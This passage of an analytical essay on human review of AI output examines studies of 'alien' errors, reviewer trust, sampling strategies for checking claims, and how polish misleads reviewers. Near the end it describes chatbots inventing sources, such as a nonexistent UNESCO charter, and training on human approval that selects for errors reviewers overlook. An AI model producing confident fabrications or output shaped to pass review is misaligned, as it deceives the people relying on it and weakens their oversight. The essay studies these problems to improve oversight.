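People also form expectations from a model's earlier answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such generalisations from one question to another, using questions from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks. For most randomly chosen pairs, seeing the answer to one question did not change anyone's estimate for the other, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs where it would.

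They give an example in which a better model does worse in use. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question. But a user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, while a user impressed by the second may give it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of the second model's answers will then be wrong, compared with none of the first model's.

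To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's beliefs matched their performance. For a single question the score is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the estimated belief that it will answer correctly, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. A user with weight *α* should rely on the model only when *b* is at least *α* ÷ (1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 did best at the 50% threshold, with 0.569, and worst at 99%, with 0.379. Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, scored lowest at 50% (0.466) and highest at 99% (0.392).

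The reversal at the 99% threshold is small, and it depends on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs estimated by the researchers' own prediction model, so the exact order of the eight models is uncertain. The level of the scores is more informative than their order. When *α* is 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about the questions that the model got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that, on average, people would have put the chance of a right answer to those questions at around 60%, whichever model they were using.

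Vafa and colleagues studied which questions people would give to a model, not which answers they would check. A reviewer who trusts a model with a kind of question would presumably also check its answers to such questions less. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with models from 2025 or 2026, and the researchers expected that people's generalisations might change as people got to know the technology.

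Success on one task can mislead people about performance on another, whether they are judging a person or a language model. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that changing a single word could make an everyday reasoning problem easier or harder for both models and people. For both groups, high accuracy on one problem did not guarantee high accuracy on another that seemed to need the same knowledge. Reviewers might therefore overestimate human colleagues too, despite having more experience with them.

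### Where newer models fail

Recent tests disagree about whether human difficulty is still a useful guide to where AI will make errors. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) uses Dutch puzzles in which the solver has to find the one word that fits three clues. For example, *advocaat* is a lawyer, an egg liqueur and the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted each of the 200 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 95.3% of the 57 puzzles that all three people had solved and 72.5% of the 43 that none of them had.

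By these figures, just over half of Sol's errors were on the hardest 21.5% of the puzzles, and about 12% were on the easiest 28.5%. Human difficulty predicted Sol's errors somewhat better than those of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, which made only about 36% of its errors on the hardest puzzles. But Sol still failed nearly one in twenty of the puzzles that everyone had solved.

Results on vision tasks are the opposite. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 85 images that require repeated looking, such as counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph or following a tangled rope from one end to the other. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, but they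 often failed to notice when those programs had gone wrong.

The contrast between AI performance in clock reading and in mathematics is weaker evidence of uneven competence within one model, because the summary in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does not say whether the top model at clock reading also won a gold medal in mathematics.

Other evidence suggests that how hard a task is for people is a weak guide to how hard it is for AI. In the ARC puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied, people's and models' success rates were only weakly correlated. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short written answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well the AI agreed with them. Agreement between markers is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though, since markers also disagree when the marking guide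 is vague.

Zhang and colleagues chose questions to target a suspected weakness, so their results cannot show what share of errors in ordinary work occurs on tasks people find easy. Faults in the test also cause some apparent failures on easy questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked sets of simple questions and found that, in most sets, most of the supposed model errors came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. Even after the corrections, almost every model of the time made mistakes on almost every set.

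AI errors in text seem to be more common where people struggle, with some on items that almost anyone would get right. For some visual tasks, most errors fall on items people find easy. A reviewer would therefore need to treat a report's readings from charts or photographs separately from its prose.

### Signs of doubt

A reviewer's other guide is any doubt the author shows. A person who does not know something will often leave a gap or write "check this". Van Noord and Voors classified the failed answers of Sol and of one person who attempted all the puzzles. After they removed answers that turned out to be acceptable, 47 of the person's 78 failures were blanks, compared with 7 of Sol's 25. The person left a line blank when they had no good enough answer, while Sol did so when it ran out of its text allowance going over the same candidates. A reviewer would see most of the person's failures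 at a glance but would have to know or work out the answers to find most of Sol's.

Some systems report their confidence as a number, and two properties of these numbers are easy to confuse. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find the errors.

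*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured calibration and discrimination in AI agents. Calibration generally improved with model size. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, a test of customer service tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant. Some of the newest models did worse on GAIA than earlier ones. So an agent's confidence may be a useful guide to its errors in some kinds of work and not in others, and it does not necessarily become more useful as models improve.

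A reviewer can also check for uncertainty by asking the model the same thing again, as Schneier and Sanders suggest. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared how often models followed an instruction once with how often they did so across ten closely related prompts. The drop averaged 3.1 percentage points for the most reliable kind of instruction and 41.0 for one about letter case, where Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 12.0%. A person who can write in the required case once can do it ten times, so this is an alien pattern. Repeated prompts would expose it, but not an error that the model makes every time. Even when a reviewer examines the passage containing an error, confident, fluent wording can keep them from recognizing it.

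### Checking 20 claims out of 100

Suppose a document contains 100 claims, five of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check only the 20 that people would find hardest. If the errors are mostly in claims that people find hard, perhaps four of the five will be among those 20. If the errors are spread evenly, the reviewer can expect to examine one, the same as by picking 20 claims at random. Checking the hardest claims is worse than checking at random only if the hardest fifth of the claims contains less than a fifth of the errors, which requires errors to be concentrated in claims that people expect to be correct.

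The table gives the number of errors, out of five, that a reviewer would be expected to examine. Its second row assumes the errors are distributed like Sol's on the Dutch puzzles. The last column is for a reviewer who checks the ten hardest claims and ten random ones from the remaining 90. It assumes any errors among the 20 hardest claims are spread evenly within that group.

| Where the errors fall | 20 hardest | 20 at random | 10 hardest and 10 at random |
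|---|---|---|---|
| Four among the 20 hardest claims | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| As on the Dutch puzzles | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Spread evenly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| None among the 20 hardest claims | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Targeted checking would find more than twice as many errors as random checking on the Dutch puzzles, but it might find none on a task like counting patches of grassland, where models fail and people do not expect them to.

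Targeted checking can be the better policy overall and still miss every alien error. In the first row, one error lies outside the 20 hardest claims. If it is on a claim that almost anyone would get right, it is alien, and a reviewer who checks only the 20 hardest claims will not examine it. That reviewer examines 80% of all the errors, but *s* for the alien one is zero. So the argument from attention can hold for alien errors even where AI errors mostly follow human difficulty.

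Reviewers also have to work out which claims are hardest, and asking a model is not yet a good substitute for knowing the subject. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to predict how difficult students would find exam questions. Their predictions had a correlation with actual difficulty of only 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

### Are absurd errors obvious?

One reply to the argument is that a truly alien error is easy to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) says that "Obvious hallucinations are easy to catch" and that the real trouble comes from false answers that sound convincing. Someone who skims a page without checking anything may still stop at a sentence in which cabbages eat goats. For errors like that, a quick read counts as examination, so *s* is much higher than the 20-claim example suggests.

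Many alien errors look plausible. Zhang and colleagues describe models that count five or six of ten objects and then stop. The answer "six" looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't count the objects. All of Sol's wrong answers to the Dutch puzzles were related to the clues, and more than half fitted two of the three. Such errors are obvious only to a reviewer who redoes the task, and reviewers skip that work when a task looks easy.

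Obvious errors also help by putting the reviewer on guard. Using a prediction model, Vafa and colleagues estimated that people would change their mind about a second question 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. A reviewer who sees the Lyon office listed in Belgium may well go back and check the other addresses. If a document's only alien errors are plausible ones, the reviewer gets no such warning.

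### Learning a model's weak spots

With experience, reviewers can stop relying on human difficulty to decide what to check. Someone who has often seen a model miscount objects in photographs will start to check its counts. The error is still alien, but the reviewer now knows where to look for it. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) similarly treats jagged intelligence as a problem of how systems fail as well as how often. Failures that people can anticipate are easier to correct.

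Reviewers can learn models' weak spots more easily if different models share them. All six models that Zhang and colleagues tested failed on most of the visual tasks, and *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found the same errors across a range of language models. A reviewer who switches to another company's model may therefore not have to learn its weak spots from scratch.

New releases are a bigger problem. Accuracy on the Dutch puzzles rose from 59.2% with GPT-4.1 to 88.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, about fifteen months later. A reviewer who had learned to distrust every such answer would waste much of their effort on the newer model and have less left for whatever it now gets wrong. Reviewers also learn more slowly as models improve. A reviewer who checks 50 answers of one kind will see about 20 errors if the model is wrong 40% of the time, but only about one if it is wrong 2% of the time, which is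 not enough to reveal a pattern.

### Random checks

Random sampling makes alien errors as likely to be examined as human-like ones. If the reviewer checks 20% of the claims at random, *s* is 0.2 for both kinds. Which kind is harder to catch then depends only on how often the reviewer recognizes and corrects each. With the invented rates used earlier for those two steps, the reviewer would catch 6% of human-like errors and 17% of alien ones.

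If five of a document's 100 claims are wrong, a random sample of 20 claims has a 68% chance of including at least one error, but on average it leaves four of the five unexamined. To have a 95% chance of examining all five, the reviewer would have to check 99 claims. Random checks are therefore a poor way to correct a single document, but they are much better for finding out how often a system is wrong and on what.

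The sample size needed for that depends on the error rate. If a model misreads 10% of charts, a random sample of 29 readings has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If it misreads 1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The reviewer has to check each sampled reading against the chart, however easy it looks, and draw a new sample when the model changes.

A random sample of all of a system's work can also miss errors concentrated in a small part of it. If chart readings make up 2% of the claims, a random sample of 100 claims will include about two of them. An organisation can avoid this by sampling separately from each kind of work, such as calculations, citations, chart readings and plain facts. Reviewers can then spend most of their time on the kinds with the most errors and check a smaller random sample of the rest, in case errors become more common there.

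## Experiments that varied how human-like the errors were

An experimenter can compare the two arguments directly by giving people advice from systems that are wrong equally often but on different items. If people miss more errors from one system than from another, the difference must come from which items the systems get wrong.

Kahneman (2021) drew a similar contrast between kinds of mistake in *A Conversation on Human and Machine Intelligence*, an interview at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. He was asked what a modern version of the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, would look like. According to AIhub's *NeurIPS2021 invited talks round-up* (2022), he suggested that the test might be whether a system avoids absurd mistakes. It would still make the kinds of mistakes people make, but not the kinds they find funny. He also wondered whether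 there was a finite list of absurd mistakes that developers could work through. A system that avoided them would seem more sensible, but it might also be harder to supervise if people overlook its remaining mistakes.

### Equally accurate aids with different errors

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, took Kahneman's remark as one starting point for an online experiment with 901 people in the United States. It concerned decision aids, programs that recommend an answer but leave the decision to a person. The participants worked on one of three tasks, each with two possible answers:

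- whether a person in a photograph was over or under 21;
- whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years;
- whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again.

Each task had 50 cases. In the first stage, 305 people, about 100 per task, judged the cases without help so the researchers could see which ones people get wrong. Average accuracy was 72% for age and 59% for each of the other two tasks. All three tasks included cases that nearly everyone got right and cases that most people got wrong.

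The researchers then made the aids by hand, changing some of the correct answers to wrong ones. The human-like aids were wrong on the cases that people had found hardest, the reversed aids were wrong on the cases that people had found easiest, and a third kind was wrong on random cases. Within each task, the three kinds were equally accurate. Each kind came in two versions. One was as accurate as a majority vote of the people in the first stage (76% for age, 60% for reoffending and 64% for dating), and the other was right 84% of the time.

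Two defendants show the difference. One was a 27-year-old man with three prior crimes, charged with a domestic violence misdemeanour. The other was a 34-year-old woman with twelve prior crimes, charged with possessing cocaine. In the first stage, 89% of people predicted that the man would reoffend and 94% predicted that the woman would, but only the woman did. The human-like aid predicted that both would reoffend, so it was wrong about the man. The reversed aid predicted that neither would, so it was wrong about the woman, a mistake that only 6% of people made.

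The human-like aids tended to err where people did. Their wrong answers also matched people's, because each question had two possible answers and therefore only one wrong one. The causes of the errors were different, since the researchers had placed the aids' errors themselves.

The other 596 people took part in the main test, each working through all 50 cases with one aid. For each case they gave an answer, saw the aid's answer, and then gave a final one. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid had been right, which let them form an idea of the aid's strengths and weaknesses. They got no feedback on the remaining 25, but they gained ten cents for every correct answer and lost ten for every wrong one.

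### When the aid disagreed

When an aid contradicted the answer participants had just given, they took its advice 43% of the time if the aid was human-like, 31% if it was random and 26% if it was reversed. The 17-percentage-point difference between human-like and reversed aids is about as large as the effect of accuracy. Participants were 18 points more likely to take such advice from the aids that were 84% accurate than from the less accurate ones.

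Participants still switched to the aid's answer more often overall with reversed aids (15% of all cases) than with human-like ones (11%), because the reversed aids disagreed with them far more often. Participants' initial answers matched the aid's in 43% of cases with reversed aids and 74% with human-like ones.

Participants underrated the accuracy of the reversed aids. Both kinds of aid were right about 75% of the time, and the instructions had stated how accurate the aid was, but participants' estimates averaged about 74% for the human-like aids and about 68% for the reversed ones. They also found the reversed aids less useful and less predictable.

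### How many of the aids' errors survived

The figures of 43% and 26% combine good advice with bad, which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues separate in a regression. They estimate that participants took wrong opposing advice 21.0% of the time from random aids, about 34% from human-like aids (12.7 points higher), and about 12% from reversed aids (8.8 points lower).

An aid's error can also survive because the participant made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The paper's other figures show roughly how often this happened. Let *A* be the share of cases in which the participant's first answer agreed with the aid, *h* the participant's accuracy without help, *e* the aid's error rate, and *w* the share of the aid's errors that the participant also made. The participant and the aid agree when both are right or both are wrong. The participant is right either along with the aid or when only the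 aid is wrong. Subtracting the second share from the first removes the cases in which both are right:

*A* − *h* = *ew* − *e*(1 − *w*) = *e*(2*w* − 1)

and therefore

*w* = ½ × (1 + (*A* − *h*) ÷ *e*)

Averaged over the three tasks and both versions of the aids, *h* is about 0.633 and *e* is about 0.247. *A* was 0.744 for human-like aids, so *w* is about 0.72.

The share of the aid's errors that reached the final answer is *w* + (1 − *w*) × *t*, where *t* is the share of wrong advice that participants took when it contradicted their first answer. This ignores the very few participants who first agreed with the aid and then changed their answer.

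| | Human-like | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant made the same mistake alone (*w*) | 72% | 35% | 9% |
| Participant took the wrong advice after answering correctly (*t*) | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Aid's errors that reached the final answer | 82% | 49% | 20% |

By this estimate, participants let through four times as large a share of the errors from human-like aids as from reversed ones. The exact values of *w* don't change this comparison much. With rounder values of 65% for human-like aids and 10% for reversed ones, participants would let through 77% and 21% of the errors, respectively.

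Nearly all of the difference comes from mistakes that participants had already made. If no one had switched from a right answer to the aid's wrong one, 72% of the human-like aids' errors would still have gone uncaught, compared with 9% of the reversed aids'. Switching added only about ten percentage points in each case. Participants who were right switched more often with human-like aids, but fewer participants were right to begin with.

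This part of the result follows from the design, because the researchers placed the human-like aids' errors exactly where people go wrong. It confirms that shared mistakes pass review when reviewers rely on their own judgement, but it doesn't show how often real systems share people's mistakes. The researchers did not build in the other difference, that participants who had the right answer were almost three times as likely to abandon it for a human-like aid as for a reversed one (34% versus 12%).

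Of the three steps in catching an error, disagreeing with wrong advice counts as recognising the error, and then keeping the right answer counts as correcting it. Participants recognised 28% of the human-like aids' errors and corrected 66% of those, so they caught about 18%. They recognised 91% of the reversed aids' errors and corrected 88% of those, so they caught about 80%. If these rates held in ordinary review, alien errors would be harder to catch only if reviewers examined them less than 23% as often as human-like ones (0.18 ÷ 0.80).

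The reversed aids also improved participants' answers slightly more. By the same arithmetic, accuracy rose from about 63% to 73% with reversed aids and to 70% with human-like ones, a difference Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe as borderline significant. The gap could have been much larger, because either the participant or the aid was right in about 98% of cases with reversed aids, compared with 82% with human-like ones. However, participants with a reversed aid also turned down more good advice.

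### Telling good advice from bad

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants took more good advice from human-like aids, but also more bad advice. They conclude that their results do not show that making an aid more or less human-like helps people tell good advice from bad.

The same regression gives some reason to doubt this conclusion. It measures how much more often participants took opposing advice when it was right than when it was wrong:

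| | Human-like | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took opposing advice that was right | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Took opposing advice that was wrong | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Difference in points, before rounding | 13.0 | 15.6 | 23.5 |

Participants were 1.4 times as likely to take right advice as wrong advice from a human-like aid, and about three times as likely from a reversed aid. The difference between how often they took right and wrong advice was 7.9 points larger with reversed aids than with random ones (significant at the 1% level). With human-like aids, the difference was not reliably smaller than with random ones. On this measure, participants were better at separating good advice from bad when the aid's errors were unlike their own.

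The cases themselves may explain this result, though, rather than anything participants had learned about the aids. A reversed aid gives wrong advice only on the easiest cases. Someone who is sure that a defendant with twelve prior crimes will reoffend can reject the opposite prediction without knowing anything about the aid. A human-like aid gives wrong advice only on cases that most people get wrong. The few participants who got such a case right were probably less sure of their answer, and so more likely to switch to the aid's wrong one.

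The regression adjusts for this only in part. It accounts for people changing their minds more often on some cases than on others. But on an easy case, people would probably give up a right answer rarely and a wrong answer readily, and a single adjustment for each case can't capture both tendencies.

The random aids could help separate the explanations, because some of their errors fall on the same hard cases as the human-like aids' errors. The useful comparison is between participants who first answered one of these cases correctly and then saw the same wrong advice from either kind of aid. If they switched to the wrong answer more often with the human-like aid, the case couldn't explain the difference, but their experience of the aid probably would. The published regressions do not include this comparison.

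The distinction may matter little to someone who manages reviewers. Real alien errors also occur on questions that people find easy, so a reviewer who has worked out the answer will usually be sure of it. The distinction matters more for training, because if certainty about the case explains the result, teaching reviewers about a model's typical errors would not necessarily help them reject its bad advice.

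### What happens when nobody has to answer first

Participants had to answer each case before they saw the aid's answer, so they examined every case the aid got wrong. The results therefore don't test the argument about attention, because the accountant with the 60-page report reads the list without first working out where each office is.

Reviewers who answer before seeing the aid's answer are probably helped most with alien errors. Someone who has already judged the age of a clearly middle-aged man will notice at once if the aid says he is under 21. Someone who sees the aid's answer first, in a long column of similar ones, may never form their own judgement. The order may matter less in hard cases, since many people would have made the same mistake anyway.

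These tasks also give reviewers less chance to check the answer than most reviews of AI text do. Nobody can check during the experiment whether a defendant will reoffend, so reviewers can disagree with a prediction but can't confirm that it is wrong. In contrast, an accountant can look up an address, and a scholar can search for a cited paper. Being able to check should help reviewers catch both human-like and alien errors, but only if they see a reason to check, and a reviewer who shares a misconception may not.

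The advice was one of two answers, with no explanation. This format excludes alien errors that look human, such as invented citations, which participants might not have rejected so readily.

Real systems, such as the models that LeGris and colleagues tested on ARC puzzles, would also fall somewhere between a random aid and a human-like one. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not test professionals, and they suggest repeating the test with people who use such aids at work, such as judges. Judges may be right about more of the hard cases, or they may make the same mistakes as the public.

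### How an error on an easy task affects trust

People who notice an alien error may treat the system differently afterwards. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) studied this with an automated aid that helped people detect targets. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and the errors were either misses or false alarms.

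In both experiments, people whose aid had failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They set a lower threshold for deciding that a target was there, and they performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. In the first experiment, the aid that missed easy targets did not miss difficult ones, so people who distrusted it on difficult trials were rejecting good help. The researchers suggest telling operators about an aid's specific limitations so that they can better judge when to rely on it.

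Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation they call human projection. When people judge an AI's ability from its performance on a task, they consider how hard the task is for humans, as they would when judging a person. Someone who fails an easy arithmetic problem is probably bad at arithmetic, but failing a hard one is only weak evidence of that. If an AI's failures don't follow human difficulty, people conclude too much when it fails a task that humans find easy.

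They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, and whether it failed a problem was unrelated to how many people had failed it. Some participants tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Others estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. With each ten-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a problem, the average estimate fell by about three points for ChatGPT and almost seven for a person. Participants therefore expected problems that were harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, though to a lesser degree. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, but it solved about 80% at every level of difficulty.

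Next, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw it succeed or fail on another problem, and revised their estimate. A failure lowered the estimate more if the failed problem was easy for people, but the effect was small, with a difference of about five points between a typical easy problem and a typical hard one. A success raised the estimate more if the solved problem was hard, and difficulty had about twice as strong an effect for successes as for failures.

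These results are limited evidence about current AI because they come from an older model. ChatGPT failed about as often on problems people find easy as on ones they find hard, but this was GPT-3.5 on one set of problems. Newer models can have more trouble with the problems people find harder, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the Dutch puzzles. The finding about people's expectations may hold for longer, but how much those expectations mislead people depends on the model.

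### Does experience correct the expectation?

In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people 60 decisions about whether to hand a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI. After each decision, participants saw whether the person or AI they chose had solved the problem. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems.

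At the end, participants chose a policy for 20 more problems. Half the participants had seen the AI with a name, typing out its answers like a chatbot. Of these, 34% overused the AI by giving it both kinds of problem, and 55% chose the best policy. The other half had seen the AI as a neutral "black box"; 15% of them gave it both kinds, and 73% chose the best policy. The researchers had picked success rates that made overuse likely, so the 34% isn't an estimate of how often it happens elsewhere. Participants in an earlier sample were not told in the instructions that one set of problems was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. In that sample, the neutral presentation also reduced overuse but did not lead more people to choose the best policy.

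Some people continued to trust the AI on easy problems even after a long run of feedback, and those are the problems where an AI's errors are most likely to be alien. This goes further than the surveys of expectations because participants acted on their beliefs. But like Vafa and colleagues' survey, the experiment measured which tasks people would hand over to the AI, not which answers they would check.

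The comparison between presentations suggests that presenting a tool less like a colleague may be a cheap way for organisations to reduce reviewers' assumptions about where its mistakes will be. The groups had only 58 and 59 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Unreasonable answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied errors made by Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to the closest one in a stock of prepared questions and shows that question's answer. Because people have vetted the answers, its typical error is to give sound advice on something the user did not ask about. If a user asks for the best brand of car seat, for example, Dewey might explain where in the car to put the seat or discuss brands of baby food.

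Both answers are useless to the parent, but a person would be more likely to misunderstand the question in the first way. The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which two users asked the same thing in different words and got equally unhelpful answers. Parents rated how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand each question as the chatbot had. The researchers kept five pairs in which one error seemed much more reasonable than the other. The less reasonable error is closer to an alien one, though neither is necessarily alien in the strict sense.

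They then recruited 905 parents and expectant parents for the main experiment. Each read three useful conversations followed by two failures, either both reasonable or both unreasonable. Trust in the chatbot fell after both kinds of failure, but it fell 75% more when the failures were unreasonable. Participants' estimates of how often the chatbot answered correctly also fell 80% more after unreasonable failures.

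At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot. These were roughly 15 and 6 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

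Participants treated Dewey's unreasonable errors as evidence about its general ability, although its reasonable errors were just as unhelpful. The researchers thought the unreasonable errors were no stronger evidence of a bad chatbot. Dewey had returned its closest match in both cases, and most of its answers were good.

### More watchful, or just less willing to use the tool?

Losing trust in an AI helps a reviewer only if the reviewer then checks more or reads more carefully. The parents could stop using the chatbot. An employee whose company requires an AI tool has to keep using it, and might check its output more closely, reject more of it without looking, or carry on as before.

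In *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey measured whether people checked an automated aid's diagnoses. They trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and warned them that the aid was not perfect. When something broke, the aid named the fault, and the student could accept the diagnosis or first open the relevant readings to verify it. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then worked correctly for a while, and at the end of the session it gave every student a wrong diagnosis.

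Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure (20.4%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5%). In the two groups that worked with the aid longest, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. Trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but the extra checking did not fade. A survey of trust at that point would have missed this lasting effect on behaviour. For the same reason, the parents' lower trust in Dewey does not show how carefully they would have checked it.

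Noticing an error may also make people read more attentively. Of the eleven students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what the readings had shown. If an early failure prevents some of these lapses, it makes people more likely to recognise what the evidence means as well as to examine it, though eleven students are too few to measure either effect.

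The students also learned about the early failure in a way that many reviewers would not, because the alarm stayed red if they ordered the wrong repair. A reviewer who accepts a false sentence in a report gets no such signal, and has to recognise at least one error unaided before it can serve as a warning. In the experiment with synthetic aids, participants recognised far more of the reversed aids' errors than of the human-like ones. This suggests that alien errors are more likely to provide that first warning when people examine them, and if they also damage trust more, they may lead to more checking afterwards.

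The extra checking may not cover the part of the work that contains the next alien error. Madhavan and colleagues found that failures on easy trials made people more suspicious on difficult ones. Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to revise their estimates only for hard problems, and an easy failure lowered those estimates too. If reviewers take an alien error as a sign of low general ability but still expect most mistakes in the hard parts, they will recheck the hard parts. The accountant who finds the Lyon office listed in Belgium might recheck the deferred tax calculation and still not read the rest of the list.

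Reichenbach and colleagues measured checking, and Dreyfuss and Raux varied how reasonable the errors were, but neither study did both. A single experiment could do so by giving reviewers a long AI-written document and too little time to check all of it. The experimenter would point out either a human-like or an alien error near the beginning. The document would contain more errors of both kinds, spread over easy and difficult passages, and software would record which sources each reviewer opened. The results would show whether the warning led to more checks, where reviewers made them, and how many of the remaining errors of each kind they caught. The experiment would also need a group that saw no early error, since any reminder that the document contains mistakes might have the same effect.

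## Wrong answers trained to look right

In the advice experiments, people rejected most of the alien errors they examined, but the advice was a short answer with no explanation, such as "over 21". A language model usually adds paragraphs of explanation, often with references, which can make an alien error look like competent human work, as with the invented citations described earlier.

*Plausibility as Failure* describes a similar case. The researchers asked chatbots about things that did not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. LeChat, Mistral's chatbot, replied that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025, then explained its purpose, with references.

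Sometimes the cause lies outside the model. AI agents run inside a harness, ordinary software that gives them instructions and tools and passes on their answers. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 58 failed runs of a multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A user who saw only that answer might not know about the shutdown.

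### Why polish says less about a model

Much of the time a human author spends on fluent prose, tidy structure and complete references also goes into getting the content right. A person listing ten papers with their authors and journals normally has to look them up, and will notice if one of them doesn't exist. A model can produce a well-formed reference to an invented paper as easily as to a real one, and, as Schneier and Sanders noted, its tone is equally confident in both cases.

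How much a reviewer can learn from polish depends on how much more common it is in right answers than in wrong ones:

odds of being right, given polish = odds before × P(polished if right) ÷ P(polished if wrong)

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all answers are right, whether a person or a model wrote them. Among the human answers, 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones are polished, so a polished human answer has a 75% chance of being right. Among the model's answers, 98% of the right ones and 96% of the wrong ones are polished, so a polished model answer has a 50.5% chance of being right. A reviewer who reads the model's answers as if a person had written them will put that chance at 75%.

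The three evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure*, who were researchers on the project and knew its purpose, made this kind of mistake. They tended to treat long answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or led nowhere. Gemini correctly said that the UNESCO charter did not exist but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the field, and none of the evaluators objected. The study had only three evaluators and did not count missed errors, so it can't show how common the habit is. The paper also cites Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that users trusted answers more when they were longer or included phrases such as "I am sure", even if the answers were less accurate.

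### When the original is there to compare

Showing reviewers the source might help, since they could then judge the content directly. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 306 people, almost all of them native English speakers. Participants believed that a program was translating English texts into Chinese and back, but the researchers had prepared the results in advance. One version was a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase that prioritized readability. In the other, a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase had dropped or simplified. Participants saw one of the two versions next to the original and rated its quality on a seven-point scale.

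Readers scored the more faithful version 0.58 points higher when the originals were simple stories. The difference was only 0.02 points when the originals were passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. Yet the faithful version was closer to the original by about the same amount in both cases. On a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.71 against the other version's 0.38 for the stories, and 0.45 against 0.14 for the *Meditations*.

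People who struggle with the original may be unable to tell what is missing, so they judge the result by how well it reads. Or they may have noticed the losses but felt that the easier text made up for them. A single rating of overall quality can't separate these explanations. Mao and colleagues also collected ratings of the two versions in different periods, and the simple and difficult texts differed in genre as well as difficulty. They didn't ask participants to find errors, so the study gives no miss rate. It does suggest that having the source on the screen is not enough when reviewers find it hard to follow.

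### What training on approval leaves behind

Polish misleads reviewers because models produce it with little effort. Training can make this worse, since Bowkis and colleagues describe an optimisation pressure that leaves behind the errors human judges overlook. They claim that training optimises AI research for approval more than human research, although human researchers also write for the approval of referees and colleagues.

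To see how the selection works, suppose a system makes 100 errors of type A, which pass review 70% of the time, and 100 of type B, which pass 30% of the time. After each round of review, training removes only the errors that reviewers caught.

| Rounds of training | Type A left | Type B left | Total | Share the next review would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
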